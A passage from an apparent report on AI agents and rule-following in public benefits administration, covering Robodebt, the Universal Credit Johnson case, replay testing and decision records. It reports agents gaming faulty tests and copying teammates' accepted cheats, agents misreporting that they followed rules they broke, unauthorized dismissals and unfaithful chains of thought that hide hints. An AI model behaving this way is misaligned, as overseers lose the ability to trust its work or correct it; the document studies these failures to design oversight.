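The notes and files that agents share can also spread rule-breaking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and failed every correct solution. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, marked "accepted" or "rejected".

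When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, versus 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating to 20% when the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% still cheated when the record marked it as accepted.

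The effect carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were then given a second problem with an empty record. When they stayed in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each case in a fresh conversation therefore looks like an easy precaution.

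The agents broke the ban even though it was in all their instructions, in the same words throughout. This differs from a change in how agents interpret a rule. If a benefits agent gradually comes to treat a two-day cold as good cause, its interpretation of the standard has changed, and a memo that defines good cause more clearly could correct it. But if an agent skips a required income check because the check was missing from the approved files it consulted, a clearer memo would do little, since the rule was already clear. The office would need to correct those files, or at least stop showing them to agents as examples of accepted work.

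The boundary is less sharp in practice. Agents that copied a cheat often gave its earlier acceptance as their reason, and local habits in human offices presumably start in a similar way, with employees pointing to how things have always been done. Vaid studied only programming tasks, planted the first cheat in most experiments and used one OpenAI model for most of the agents. The danger depends heavily on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

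### Replaying 1,000 cases

A replay test runs a new version of a system on past cases and compares its decisions with the earlier ones. Suppose an office replays 1,000 cases before an upgrade. The old and new versions agree on 95% of them, and each approves 90%. The results must then look like this:

| | New version approves | New version refuses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Old version approved** | 875 | 25 | 900 |
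| **Old version refused** | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Fifty people get a different decision. Twenty-five who were approved for benefits under the old version are now refused, and 25 who were refused are now approved, so the approval rate stays at 90% and the monthly statistics don't reveal the change. The 95% agreement rate also doesn't reveal that a quarter of the old refusals were reversed.

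Much of the agreement comes from the fact that both versions approve nearly everyone. If each approved 90% of cases at random, both would approve 81% and both would refuse 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
>
> = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.72

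A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If both versions had approved half of the cases, 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90. An office should report kappa alongside the number of people whose decision changed, because a manager can't work out that number from kappa or the percentage alone.

The office should also run the old version twice on the same cases. If the two runs differ on 40 cases, most of the 50 changes are probably random variation, and canceling the upgrade would achieve little. If they differ on only two, the upgrade has changed how the system interprets some part of the policy. Sorting the 50 cases by the rule that decided them may show which part. If 30 of them were decided under the "good cause" standard, that would suggest the system now interprets that standard differently, even if half of those decisions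 changed in each direction.

High agreement between two versions doesn't show that either is right. A new system that matched every decision TennCare's software made in early 2019 would have wrongly ended Michael Hill's Medicaid again, while one that put him in the correct category would have had a lower agreement score. Consistency across repeated runs of one model doesn't show that its answers are right either. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* reports that one model answered 24 of 30 contract questions consistently and another answered 25, but three of the first model's consistent answers and four of the second's were wrong.

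Somebody therefore has to read the files. Experienced staff could re-decide the 50 changed cases and a random sample of the 950 unchanged ones, without knowing which version had made which decision. If they checked 100 unchanged cases and found no errors, the error rate across all 950 could still be as high as about 3%, or 28 people.

### Keeping a reading stable

Keeping the model version fixed prevents unexpected upgrades, and requires little more than asking the vendor for a dated version and logging it with each decision. It doesn't remove random variation, as Ayyagari found, and it works only as long as the vendor offers that version. Ayyagari had planned to compare two generations of Gemini Pro, but the cloud service withdrew the older one during the study. An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it for as long as it likes, but must then accept that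 model's weaknesses.

Rules given to an agent need dates, just as rules written in code do, so that a search for a March case returns only passages in force in March. The agent's notes on earlier cases should also carry dates and rule versions, and should expire when the underlying rule changes. Dates don't help when the interpretation of a rule changes but its text doesn't.

A fixed suite of test cases can catch such a shift. For a model, each case should appear in several wordings and run several times. The suite must change whenever the rules do, or it will penalize a system for applying the new ones. It also covers only the situations its writers anticipated, and it would have missed the caseworkers who learned to enter "yes".

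People can find that kind of drift by periodically sampling cases, provided they read the household's letter instead of relying on what a caseworker entered. Sampling can miss rare problems, though. If drift affects one case in 200, a random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing no affected case. Reviewers will find more if they also oversample refusals and cases on which repeated runs disagreed. Two people should review each file independently. If they keep disagreeing about the same kind of case, the rule is probably unclear, and neither a better model nor a larger sample will fix that.

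## When the meaning of a rule is disputed

If a manual misstates the law, even following it perfectly is unlawful, and software that never deviates from it will treat everyone unlawfully. The risk is greatest when a rule's meaning or lawfulness is disputed.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government calculated debts by a method that had no basis in law. In Britain, judges found that the government had read its Universal Credit regulations correctly but had acted irrationally by not amending them.

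### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, began the Robodebt scheme as a pilot in 2015. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme aimed to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The law based each fortnight's benefit on the person's earnings in that fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The department divided the annual figure by 26 and, unless the person supplied better evidence, assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. If that amount was more than they had reported, the system issued a debt notice.

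Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses their job, and claims benefits from January to June. In this simplified version of the real test, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
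| Benefit due on actual earnings | Not claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$50 |

The system would conclude that the department had overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights:

> alleged debt = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

The person had truthfully reported no earnings in those fortnights and owed nothing. The 10% penalty that the department added to some debts would bring the demand to A$6,435.

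Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns about the same every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging suits students particularly badly, since the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The software divided by 26 correctly every time, so a replay test would have found nothing wrong.

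### Years of warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked for legal advice before the scheme started. In November 2014 it learned that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time, and the scheme went ahead.

From 2016, people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the commission's count of 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, and another 114 in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister gives the first figure as 424. On either figure,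 the tribunal rejected the averaged debt in almost four-fifths of these cases.

On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The government neither appealed nor changed its method. The minister was criticizing a rival party's government when he said it "just pretended the decisions weren't happening", but the number of rulings supports his claim. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could comply with it and keep sending the same demands to everyone else.

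The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had read neither a key tribunal ruling nor the 2014 advice. She explained that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per employee a year. Even if most staff had other work, a small team could have looked for rulings that rejected a rule rather than a single calculation. Language models could now do the first pass cheaply, provided someone had a duty to act on the results.

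### The Amato case and its aftermath

Deanna Amato, a local government employee, learned of her alleged debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. According to The Conversation's *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now*, Centrelink claimed it had overpaid her A$2,754 in student benefits in 2012. Centrelink had sent its letters to an old address. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, argued that the government could have asked her employer for the fortnightly figures but never did.

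The government conceded the case in November 2019, shortly before trial. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the court's orders recorded that "no probative material" supported the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight. The government also agreed that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. Because both sides consented to the orders, the court never heard the government defend averaging. Victoria Legal Aid's lawyers write in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) that the concession abruptly halted the system.

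By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, by The New Daily's figures, and several people had taken their own lives while the government was pursuing them. In 2020 the government reduced the debts to zero and began paying refunds. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

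The royal commission's verdict, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), was that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal with how an agency should respond when someone disputes its reading of the law:

- A proposal for a new policy should state whether it needs a change in the law.
- If an agency leaves legal advice in draft, it should either have the advice finalized within three months or record why not.
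- Agencies should have a system for bringing tribunal decisions with significant legal or policy implications to senior officials.
- Agencies that automate decisions should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

The last recommendation resembles rules as code, but publishing the calculation would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Legal experts had publicly explained what was wrong with it three years before the government gave in. The first three recommendations matter more here because they require someone inside the agency to respond.

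The inquiries lasted into 2026. In March, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on the six people the royal commission had referred to it. The government later released a sealed chapter of the royal commission's report, once all the recommended investigations were complete (Canberra Daily, *Revealed*, 2026). In 2023, the royal commission had asked the government to consider a law to govern automated decisions across government. The member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for one in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

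An agent that had only the department's instructions would have averaged incomes as the software did. One that also had the Social Security Act in its context might have noticed that the Act counts earnings by the fortnight. But lawyers and tribunals had already told the department this, so a warning from an agent would have achieved little unless somebody had been required to respond to it.

### Two paydays in one month

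Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, is a harder case because the software applied the regulations as written. The benefit is calculated for monthly "assessment periods" that start on the date of the person's claim. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) concerned four working mothers whose paydays fell close to the end of their assessment periods.

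Danielle Johnson earned £472 a month at a school, which paid her on the last working day of each month. Her Universal Credit assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. In 2018 she received one salary on May 31. June 30 was a Saturday, so the next arrived on Friday, June 29, the last day of the same period. Both salaries counted toward that period, and none counted toward the following one.

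This cost her money because of the "work allowance", the amount a parent could earn each month before the benefit started to fall. In 2018 it was £192 for someone in Johnson's position, and Universal Credit then fell by 63 pence for each further pound. With a maximum award of about £950, the calculation works out like this:

| Salaries counted | Earnings | Deduction: 63% of earnings above £192 | Benefit |
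| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | £472 | £176 | £774 |
| Two | £944 | £474 | £476 |
| None | £0 | £0 | £950 |

Two ordinary months would bring Johnson £1,547 in benefits, while a month with two salaries followed by a month with none would bring £1,426. She permanently lost the £121 difference, which is 63% of the unused allowance. A person with her dates had four periods without a salary in 2018 and so would have lost about £484. Johnson put her loss at £500 a year.

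The swings also made budgeting very difficult. The four women described rent arrears, overdrafts and visits to food banks. Claire Woods, who wanted to become an occupational therapist, took secretarial and waitressing jobs instead because their paydays avoided the problem. The benefit was mainly meant to encourage people to work and progress, but here it discouraged them from doing so.

### The government's administrative defense

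The regulation based earned income on "the actual amounts received in that period". In 2019 the High Court held that "based on" allowed adjustment when a salary clearly belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal disagreed, "with some reluctance". The court reasoned that if officials had to work out which month a salary belonged to, they would have to do the same for a builder paid before starting a job, or a bonus for six months of sales, and the wording contained no guidance on when to adjust. The judges also accepted that Parliament had meant a computer to do the calculation, and that this was a legitimate reason to prefer a simple reading.

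So the government won on the meaning of the regulation. The women then argued that it was irrational not to add an exception for salaries that arrived early because of a weekend or bank holiday. The government's lawyer accepted that the effect on them was arbitrary and served no policy, but gave three administrative reasons for not adding the exception.

One argument was that assessment periods were never meant to match calendar months or pay cycles. The court replied that the government had chosen monthly periods because most people are paid monthly.

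Another argument was that a system for millions of people needs bright lines, which always produce hard cases. The judges agreed in general. A minimum age of 18, for example, will always exclude somebody who is nearly 18 and just as needy. But they reasoned that the regulations already contained several exceptions, and that a narrow one for early salaries would not oblige the government to make others for people with truly irregular incomes. The government could not refuse to help some people just because it was difficult to help everyone.

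The government's main argument was cost. Universal Credit's computer system had already cost £1.3 billion, and an official estimated that a new calculator would cost at least many hundreds of millions more. Another official put the minimum cost of a change at about £7.35 million. Correcting one claim by hand would take an hour and a half. The court was unconvinced, because weekends and bank holidays are known decades ahead, so software could recognize a payday that coincided with the end of a period and move the second salary to the next one. The government had also amended the regulations many times before "without fatally upsetting the computer". Documents from 2012 showed that officials had assured a minister that the system could flag unusual changes in earnings.

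The court concluded that no reasonable minister would have left the problem unsolved. It weighed how many people the problem affected (possibly 85,000), how long it lasted, how arbitrary it was and how far it worked against the benefit's aims. The judges stressed that irrationality is very hard to prove and that their ruling did not make Universal Credit as a whole unlawful.

The government changed the regulations within five months. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) explains that officials could now move a monthly salary to a different period to keep the pay cycle regular. The department estimated that the problem affected less than 1% of working claimants. According to the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020), officials would first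 make the correction manually. It applied only from November 16 and excluded people paid every four weeks. But the Court of Appeal's ruling also applied to earlier decisions. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, a judge used it to set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful, two of which the department had made before the ruling.

An agent with access to Johnson's payslips could easily have seen that her June salary arrived a day early, and it might have moved the payment to the next period. That would have been fairer, but it would have broken the regulation as the Court of Appeal read it, and only the minister had the power to create an exception.

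### How models divide over an ambiguous rule

Courts publish their readings of a rule, and higher courts can correct them. A language model usually just picks one reading of an ambiguous rule and carries on. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reach different conclusions when applying the same rule. It adapted 56 rules from the principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models, such as a rule that responses must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open-weight models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied.

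For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. These rules are vaguer than most of a benefits manual, and the models are no longer recent, so the figure is probably too high for an office today. It is more useful for finding the rules that need attention.

To compare rules, He and colleagues calculated the entropy of the judgments:

> D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

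Here P(y) is the share of judges who gave answer *y*. For a yes-or-no question, D is 0 when the judges all agree and 1 when they split evenly. Among five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

He and colleagues tried two ways of reducing disagreement. One was to tell every model how to interpret the rule, testing twelve strategies adapted from the principles judges follow. A "narrow" strategy follows the rule's wording closely, while a "broad" one considers its purpose. On the five rules that divided the models most, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when given no strategy. The strategies helped more on some rules than others, and on one of the five only a few helped.

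The other method was to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and a second judged conversations under each wording, using all twelve strategies in turn. The software kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. For another set of five disputed rules, average entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

Such a rewrite can change what the rule requires. One rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the rewritten version required only that it not "promote or condone" torture. A response that doesn't mention torture satisfies the new rule but breaks the original. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, yet He and colleagues cite this pair as an example of how meaning can shift. They also warn that their method doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended.

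The same thing could happen to "good cause". If an office replaced it with "a documented hospital stay", models and caseworkers would agree almost every time, but a parent who missed the deadline because of a child's funeral would lose benefits. Telling every model to read the clause narrowly would have a similar effect without changing the manual. Either way, the office would be making policy, so someone with that authority should approve the change.

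### Learning a new reading from feedback

A written policy can also be clear but fail to express what the organization wants. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose policy offers compensation to passengers who complain about a delay "and want to change or cancel" their flight. Read literally, this excludes passengers who only complain, although the airline supposedly meant to compensate them too.

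PolicyBank, developed at Google Cloud, is a memory that lets an agent revise its reading of disputed rules. It stores an entry for each kind of action, such as canceling an insured flight, listing the conditions that must be met before the agent takes that action. The agent looks up the relevant entries as it works. After each task, a second model reviews the agent's actions and a developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one, or leaves the memory unchanged.

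The researchers tested PolicyBank on 30 new airline and retail tasks built around gaps of this kind. Each gap first came up in an original task from τ-bench, the customer service test described earlier. The agent received feedback on that task and then tried three variations. These are the airline results with Gemini 3 Pro:

| What the agent received | Success on one attempt | Success on all four attempts |
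| --- | --- | --- |
| The written policy only | 1% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, told only whether it had passed | 31% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, also told what it should have done | 74% | 48% |
| A correction to the policy written by a person | 90% | 87% |

The PolicyBank paper reports that its system closes up to 82% of the gap to the "human oracle", the written correction in the last row. That figure comes from single attempts, where the agent's success rate rose from 1% to 74% and the oracle reached 90%. Across four attempts, PolicyBank closed only about 55% of the gap. It also raised Claude Opus 4.5's single-attempt success rate on the airline tasks from 30% to 72%.

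Most of the benefit depended on the developer's explanation, which could be as direct as "compensation should have been offered for this task". A developer who can write that is already close to correcting the policy. PolicyBank saves them the work of finding the faulty clause and turning the comment into precise conditions, which would help more with a 2,000-page manual than with a short airline policy.

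A revision can also be too broad. The airline's policy let insured passengers cancel for a full refund "given health or weather reasons". After feedback that another reason should have counted, the agent wrote a new entry that also let a passenger cancel by choice. It narrowed the entry after feedback on that mistake, so that it covered unforeseen events but not voluntary changes of plan. In a live system, customers would have received wrong decisions until someone noticed the mistake.

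### Who authorized the new reading?

PolicyBank's experiments took the "true" policy from the answer key of a test, τ-bench. Some of these answers contradict the test's written policy. Other researchers had treated the contradictions as mistakes in the answers, while Choi, Yoon and colleagues assumed that the answers were right and the policy was wrong. This assumption is reasonable for an experiment on learning, but it means the agent learned to depart from the written rules to match the answer key, even though no airline had decided, for example, that insurance should cover more than health and weather.

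In PolicyBank's proposed workflow, a "trusted developer or QA engineer" gives the feedback before the agent goes into service. In a benefits office, that person could properly correct an agent that misread a date, but would have no authority to decide that good cause covers any hospital stay. If they told the agent that it does, and the agent saved the comment as a rule, the office would have a new policy that its policy staff had never seen. Colorado's programmers changed Medicaid rules in much the same way. A Robodebt developer would presumably have told the agent that income averaging was correct, and PolicyBank would have learned that as readily as an accurate correction.

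The layers of rules described at the start suggest which questions each party may settle. A caseworker can decide how a standard applies to one household. The state's policy unit can issue a reading that binds all its caseworkers, as long as it fits the federal regulations. USDA can tell the state that its reading doesn't fit, and a court can overrule both. An office's usual practice has no authority of its own, however long the office has followed it.

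An agent can still notice that two paragraphs conflict, collect the cases that depend on the difference and draft a clarification. But the draft should not affect any decision until the policy owner, the official or unit responsible for that part of the manual, approves it. Software should enforce this by letting only the policy owner publish entries to the memory that agents use. A written instruction to the agent would be weaker protection, given that GPT-5.5 carried out a dismissal without the required authorization.

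### Four ways to handle "good cause"

In the March case, the adult who handles the household's paperwork came home from hospital on March 16, three days after the deadline, and reported the new income on March 20. One possible reading is that good cause exists if the person could not report on the day of the deadline, so the benefits continue. On a stricter reading, the household must report the day after the obstacle ends, so the benefits stop. The rule's text doesn't settle which is right. An office has four options:

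| Response | What happens to the household | Main advantage | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose one reading | The system decides at once | Same result for everyone | A wrong choice affects every similar case |
| Record several readings | The system decides only if all of them give the same result | Shows which cases depend on the dispute | Leaves those cases undecided |
| Ask the policy owner | The case waits for an answer | The answer has authority and covers later cases | Delay |
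| Leave it to a person | A caseworker weighs the explanation | Can take account of unusual facts | Caseworkers may differ |

It is fine for the policy owner to choose one reading, but programmers or models often do so by default. Recording both readings avoids this and takes little extra work. If the adult had come home on March 19 and reported it on March 20, benefits would continue under both readings. If the adult had been home since March 8, benefits would stop under both. The dispute matters only in cases between these two, where the readings lead to different results, so only those cases need anyone's attention.

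The responses also work well together. Suppose an office receives 200 late reports in a month and the two readings give the same result in 180 of them. The system can prepare those decisions as usual. The other 20 raise the same question, so the policy owner has to answer it only once. In the meantime, benefits should probably continue, since a month without food benefits can harm a family more than a month's overpayment harms the agency. Any case that is still unclear after the policy owner answers can go to a caseworker.

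None of this is appropriate when a tribunal or the agency's own lawyers have concluded that a reading is unlawful. The agency then has to stop using the reading, appeal, or get the law changed. Keeping the reading on a list of options, or sending each affected household to a caseworker, would let the agency avoid the question, as Australia's agency did.

### Uniform rules or discretion

Uniform rules let people know in advance what they must do, and they make it harder for a caseworker to favor one household over another. They are also cheaper to run. Universal Credit's automation saved administrative costs and let awards respond to a change in earnings within days. Uniform rules are easier to challenge, too. Johnson's lawyers could set out a year's paydays in a table and show exactly when the rule would fail, for their client and for thousands of others. The pattern would have been much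 harder to prove if caseworkers had decided each case individually.

Discretion is valuable because nobody can list every good reason for an exception in advance. A caseworker free to move Johnson's early salary to the next period could have corrected her award without waiting for new regulations. But discretion also makes the outcome depend on which caseworker handles the case, and a household that explains itself well may do better than another with an equally good reason. Nor does discretion fix an unlawful policy, since Robodebt's averaging would have been just as unlawful if officials had done it by hand.

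English law leaves the choice mostly to governments. In an earlier case that guided the Court of Appeal, judges accepted that a policymaker may reasonably prefer a broad rule to a finely tuned one, even if the broad rule gets some cases wrong. The factors that led the court to rule for Johnson are useful to any organization with a manual. A bright-line rule needs a written exception when it produces a bad result that is common, predictable, lasting and contrary to the rule's own purpose. A hospital stay that covers a reporting deadline is common and predictable enough to qualify. For rarer misfortunes, a clause like "good cause" and a caseworker with time to read the letter are likely to work better than a longer list of exceptions.

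## Records and reasons for each decision

After a caseworker accepts a hospital stay as good cause, a supervisor, a court or the household may want to know how the office reached its decision. An auditor who opens the file will ask what the system did, which rule and facts produced the result, and whether the rule was right.

A good answer to one of these questions can hide a bad answer to another. Australia's welfare department could have shown exactly how Robodebt calculated each debt, and the debts would still have been unlawful. In Tennessee, TEDS applied the correct limit for the category in Michael Hill's record, but the category was wrong. The agents in the HANDBOOK.md test often reported that they had followed rules they had just broken, so an office that kept only their reports wouldn't know what they had done.

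### Traces and logs

A program that runs encoded rules can save a trace, which lists its steps and the values it used. For the March case, the earlier pseudocode might produce this:

```
income        $1,620              from the pay record
limit         $1,500              in force from October 1, 2025
must_report   yes                 1,620 > 1,500
deadline      March 13            March 3 + 10 days
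late          yes                 March 20 is after March 13
good_cause    yes                 caseworker's entry
result        benefits continue   rule 3
```

Anyone with the same inputs and the same version of the program can rerun the case and get the same result. They can also change one input at a time. If they change good cause to "no", benefits stop, so the caseworker's entry decided the case. But the caseworker based that entry on their judgment of a hospital letter, and unless they wrote down their reasons, the only record of that judgment is a one-word entry.

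An agent's log covers that step in much more detail, listing the documents the agent opened, the searches it ran, the passages they returned, the actions it took and the reasons it wrote. The software around the model should record all of this as it happens, because the agent's own summary may be false.

Logs are much more reliable as evidence of what an agent did not use than of what it did use. When Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the expired lab result, its log showed that it had never opened the lab file. In the example of the schoolgirl's weekend job, a log would show that the passage about students' pay never entered the model's context. A log can also prove that the hospital letter was in the context, but not that the letter affected the decision.

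### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the idea more exact by separating the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A). In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through what the model writes:

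> P → C → A

An unfaithful model can go directly from the prompt to the answer, bypassing its written reasoning. To rule this out, the reasoning has to be sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer) and necessary (changing it would change the answer). A supervisor who reads a well-argued reason can judge only whether it is sufficient.

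The usual experiment adds a hint to a question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes work in which researchers added a line such as "the answer is C" and asked the model to justify its choice. Models usually picked C and argued for it. They almost never mentioned the hint, although they would often have chosen a different answer without it. Models trained to reason at length mention the hint more often, but still not reliably. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when such models used a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

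Researchers can sometimes see the shortcut. One model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to that answer. Another model wrote that the long side of a triangle was 16 instead of 13, then used 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the correction. Its answer was right, but following its written steps would have given a different one.

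Case files are full of possible hints. Suppose an earlier caseworker left a note in the March file, "recommend stopping benefits". An agent might follow the note but write a sensible-sounding reason about the four days between the hospital discharge and the report, without mentioning the note. To check, the office could run the case 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent accepts good cause in 4 runs with the note and 17 without it, the note affected the decision, even if the written reason doesn't mention it.

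Models also produce unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. This matters because planted hints are artificial, and a model that trusts one isn't necessarily behaving badly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models could answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and support each answer with reasoning. Its own tests also found reasoning that made no false claim about the cause but left out an important part of the decision. Auditors may find such omissions harder to notice than false claims, because there is no wrong statement to find.

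The problem is probably worse for some tasks than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right, and other evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If this carries over to benefits work, an agent's written steps for a complicated income calculation deserve more trust than its reasons for accepting or rejecting good cause, because a model could decide good cause directly from the letter.

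People's stated reasons aren't always the real ones either, and a reason can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the decision was made. A supervisor can check whether the letter contains the dates the agent gave, whether the manual allows the exception, and whether the dates satisfy it. If they don't, the decision is wrong however the model reached it. This check can't reveal an improper influence, such as the applicant's nationality, or predict how the agent will decide the next case. To test for those, the office has to change the facts and rerun the agent, as with the caseworker's note.

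### Code that outsiders can't read

Code avoids the problem of unfaithful reasons, but it helps only people who can obtain and understand it. Even experts couldn't read France's Cristal code, and the newer version wasn't public. A trace can also list every step without citing any legal basis, so someone who loses benefits can't tell which rule to dispute. TennCare's notices had the same problem.

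Fraud detection systems in public benefits are often secret, and *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes them as opaque "black boxes". *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 30 disputes over government benefits systems and records how much access the challengers got. Challengers got full access and achieved their aim in Medicaid cases in Idaho and Arkansas, while an administrative challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system failed without any access. But access isn't the only factor. California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment system without giving any, and a strong legal case may win both access and the judgment.

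Outsiders can still test a system that they can't read. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, audited Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website, which told people whether they were likely to get five kinds of benefit. They worked in four steps:

1. They used census data to generate realistic test households.
2. A script filled in the website's questions for each household and saved the answers.
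3. They translated the eligibility rules into their own code and ran it on the same households.
4. They compared the two sets of answers and looked for patterns in the conflicts.

For subsidized child care, the website classified every test household as ineligible, although at least 4.6% were potentially eligible. Those results could still have been correct for as many as 95.4% of the households, so reporting accuracy alone would have made the website look excellent. The audit also found provisions that the website had implemented incorrectly for every other benefit tested.

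Individual complaints would have been a poor way to find these errors, because each family sees only its own answer and would need to know the rules already to suspect a mistake. An unofficial answer also leaves no record, and some screening tools erase what people enter. The audit created a record, with examples that anyone could reproduce.

Escher and Banovic's audit covered only bright-line rules, and its answer key was their own code, which could also be wrong. The same limits apply to anyone who copies the audit. An office could audit an agent the same way, but would have to run each household through the agent several times.

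France requires more disclosure than most countries. Since 2016, its Digital Republic Act has required public bodies to publish the main rules of the algorithms they use in decisions about individuals, and to explain on request how an algorithm contributed to a particular decision. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained older versions of a program that the family benefits agency used to choose which households to investigate. The group found that a low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighborhood all raised a household's risk score. The agency defended the score as a way to find likely overpayments. A record of a single case would not have exposed this pattern, which appears only when someone examines how the program scores different kinds of household.

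### A record for the March case

Suppose the office uses a combined design for the March household. An agent gathers the facts and drafts a view on good cause, a caseworker accepts or rejects it, and code works out the result. The policy owner has already settled the dispute about the four-day gap. The decision record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Income $1,620; first payment March 3; report March 20; in hospital March 5 to 16; good cause "yes" | Exact rerun of the code |
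| Sources | Pay record, report form and hospital letter, as they stood on the decision date | Review |
| Rule text and version | Reporting rule and $1,500 limit, in force from October 1, 2025, with the regulation behind them | Exact rerun of the code; review of its legal basis |
| Code version | The version of the program that ran | Exact rerun of the code |
| Approved reading | Good cause exists if the person could not report on the day of the deadline; policy owner's name and date of approval | Review |
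| Model version | Dated version, settings and full instructions | Repeat run, which may differ |
| Retrieved passages | Every search, and the full text it returned, in order | Repeat run, which may differ |
| Checks | Report late: yes. Later memo on this rule: none found. Good cause decided before any stop: yes | Exact rerun of checks in code; review of the rest |
| Action | Benefits continue; notice sent March 24 | Review |
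| Reason | The adult who handles the paperwork was in hospital on March 13, the day of the deadline | Review |
| Responsible official | The caseworker who accepted good cause | Review |

Only the part of a decision made by code can be reproduced exactly. If the office keeps the facts, the dated rules and the program version, it can regenerate the whole trace years later, even without the original. It can't do this for the agent's part, because the same model version can give a different verdict when run again, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version by then. The office therefore has to store the text the agent wrote as well as the means of running the agent again.

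A repeat run also needs everything that was in the model's context, including results from earlier tool calls and any notes from other cases. If the office stores only the hospital letter and the final reason, the repeat run will give the model different input. The office should also save the model's chain of thought when the vendor provides it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer a user sees. Even so, the office should file it as the model's stated reasoning, not as proof of what caused the decision.

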